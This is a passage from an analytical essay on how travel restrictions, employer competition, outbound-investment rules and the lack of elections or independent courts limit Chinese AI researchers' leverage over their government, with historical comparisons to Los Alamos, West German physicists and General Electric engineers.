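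Changing employers may not free a researcher from the travel restrictions. Bloomberg's sources said that officials add people to the list based on their importance to the country, not just their seniority or workplace. A researcher who moved from DeepSeek to Alibaba would presumably be just as important afterwards. Being hard to replace gives researchers more leverage over a company, but in China it also makes them more likely to need the government's permission to travel.

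A researcher who earns 3 million yuan a year and has an offer of 5 million from a rival Chinese company can use it to ask for a raise of 2 million. If a foreign company would pay 10 million but officials will not let the researcher leave the country, neither Chinese company has to match that salary. If the government wants both companies to supply its police, the rival's offer doesn't help the researcher oppose that policy, because the new employer would face the same demand.

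The travel restrictions could also raise pay. Bloomberg notes that they may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff. Some engineers may ask for more money before taking a job that could prevent them, and perhaps their families, from traveling freely.

Founding a company gives a researcher more control over what it builds and sells, but the government has reportedly restricted the travel of founders, among others. Founding a company abroad while living in China is also becoming harder. According to *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》新规速递* (解, 黄 and colleagues, 2026), an outbound investment regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026 covers resident individuals as well as companies. It applies when they contribute assets or financing to gain ownership or control of a foreign business, directly or indirectly. The government has not yet issued detailed rules for individuals.

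Researchers can probably leave most safely before they become important enough to restrict. A student who takes a job abroad after graduating does not need a Chinese employer's consent, and an exit ban cannot force the student to return. According to Bloomberg, the restrictions may force engineers who want international careers to choose between staying in China and leaving sooner.

If enough young researchers stayed abroad, the Chinese government would lose people it needs and might relax the rules. The U.S. Army made a similar concession after World War II, when it improved the housing at Los Alamos because people were leaving. But the Chinese government could instead respond by restricting researchers earlier, and according to 黃, it plans to gradually extend the controls to more of them.

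### Protest and private influence

Neither Bloomberg's report in May nor 黃's account of the September expansion describes a researcher who protested or resigned over the restrictions, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. The people who described the rules would not give their names, so a researcher who objected would have good reason to do so quietly. Someone who refused military work and moved to another company might leave no public record.

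Manus's move to Singapore is a documented case of exit, but not a clear case of protest against Chinese policy. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains the move as a way around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. The founders wanted foreign money and made no public demand for a change in Chinese policy when they left.

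Private influence is harder to rule out. Timsina reported that President Xi Jinping met prominent technology executives in February 2025 and urged them to "show their talent". Founders with such access may be able to persuade officials that a rule will damage the industry. But this probably gives them little leverage, because the government can already make it difficult for them to take their skills or companies elsewhere.

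The Chinese case suggests that private employment is not enough to give scientists leverage over a government. Competition between employers can improve a researcher's position within a company, but each company is subject to the same state, which can also restrict moves abroad. A joint refusal by researchers at several companies might still hurt the government, since the restrictions imply that it considers these researchers hard to replace. But they would have to organise it under a government that could punish both them and their employers.

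Chinese AI researchers have no competitive national elections to influence and could not expect a court to overrule the leadership on national security. These limits may weaken them politically more than controls on their travel do. By contrast, the West German physicists of 1957 and the General Electric engineers of 1976 got most of their leverage from voters, and Anthropic could challenge its punishment before independent courts. Even if Beijing lifted every travel restriction, the researchers who stayed would find it much harder than American researchers to turn a disagreement with the government into political pressure.
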